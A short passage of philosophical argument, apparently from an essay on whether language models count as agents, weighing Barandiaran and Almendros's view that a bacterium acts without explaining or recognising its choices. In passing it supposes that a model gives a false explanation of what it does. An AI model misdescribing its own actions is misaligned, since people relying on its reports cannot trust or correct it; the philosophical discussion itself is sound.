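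If Barandiaran and Almendros are right, though, the model's false explanation isn't why it fails to act. They treat a bacterium as a clear example of an agent, even though it can't say why it swam towards the sugar, recognise the choice as its own or form a conscious intention beforehand. Critics who adopt their view can consistently say that the clerk acted and the model did not. But they have to give up the report, recognition and initiation requirements, and therefore the objection that models fail to act because they misdescribe what they do.
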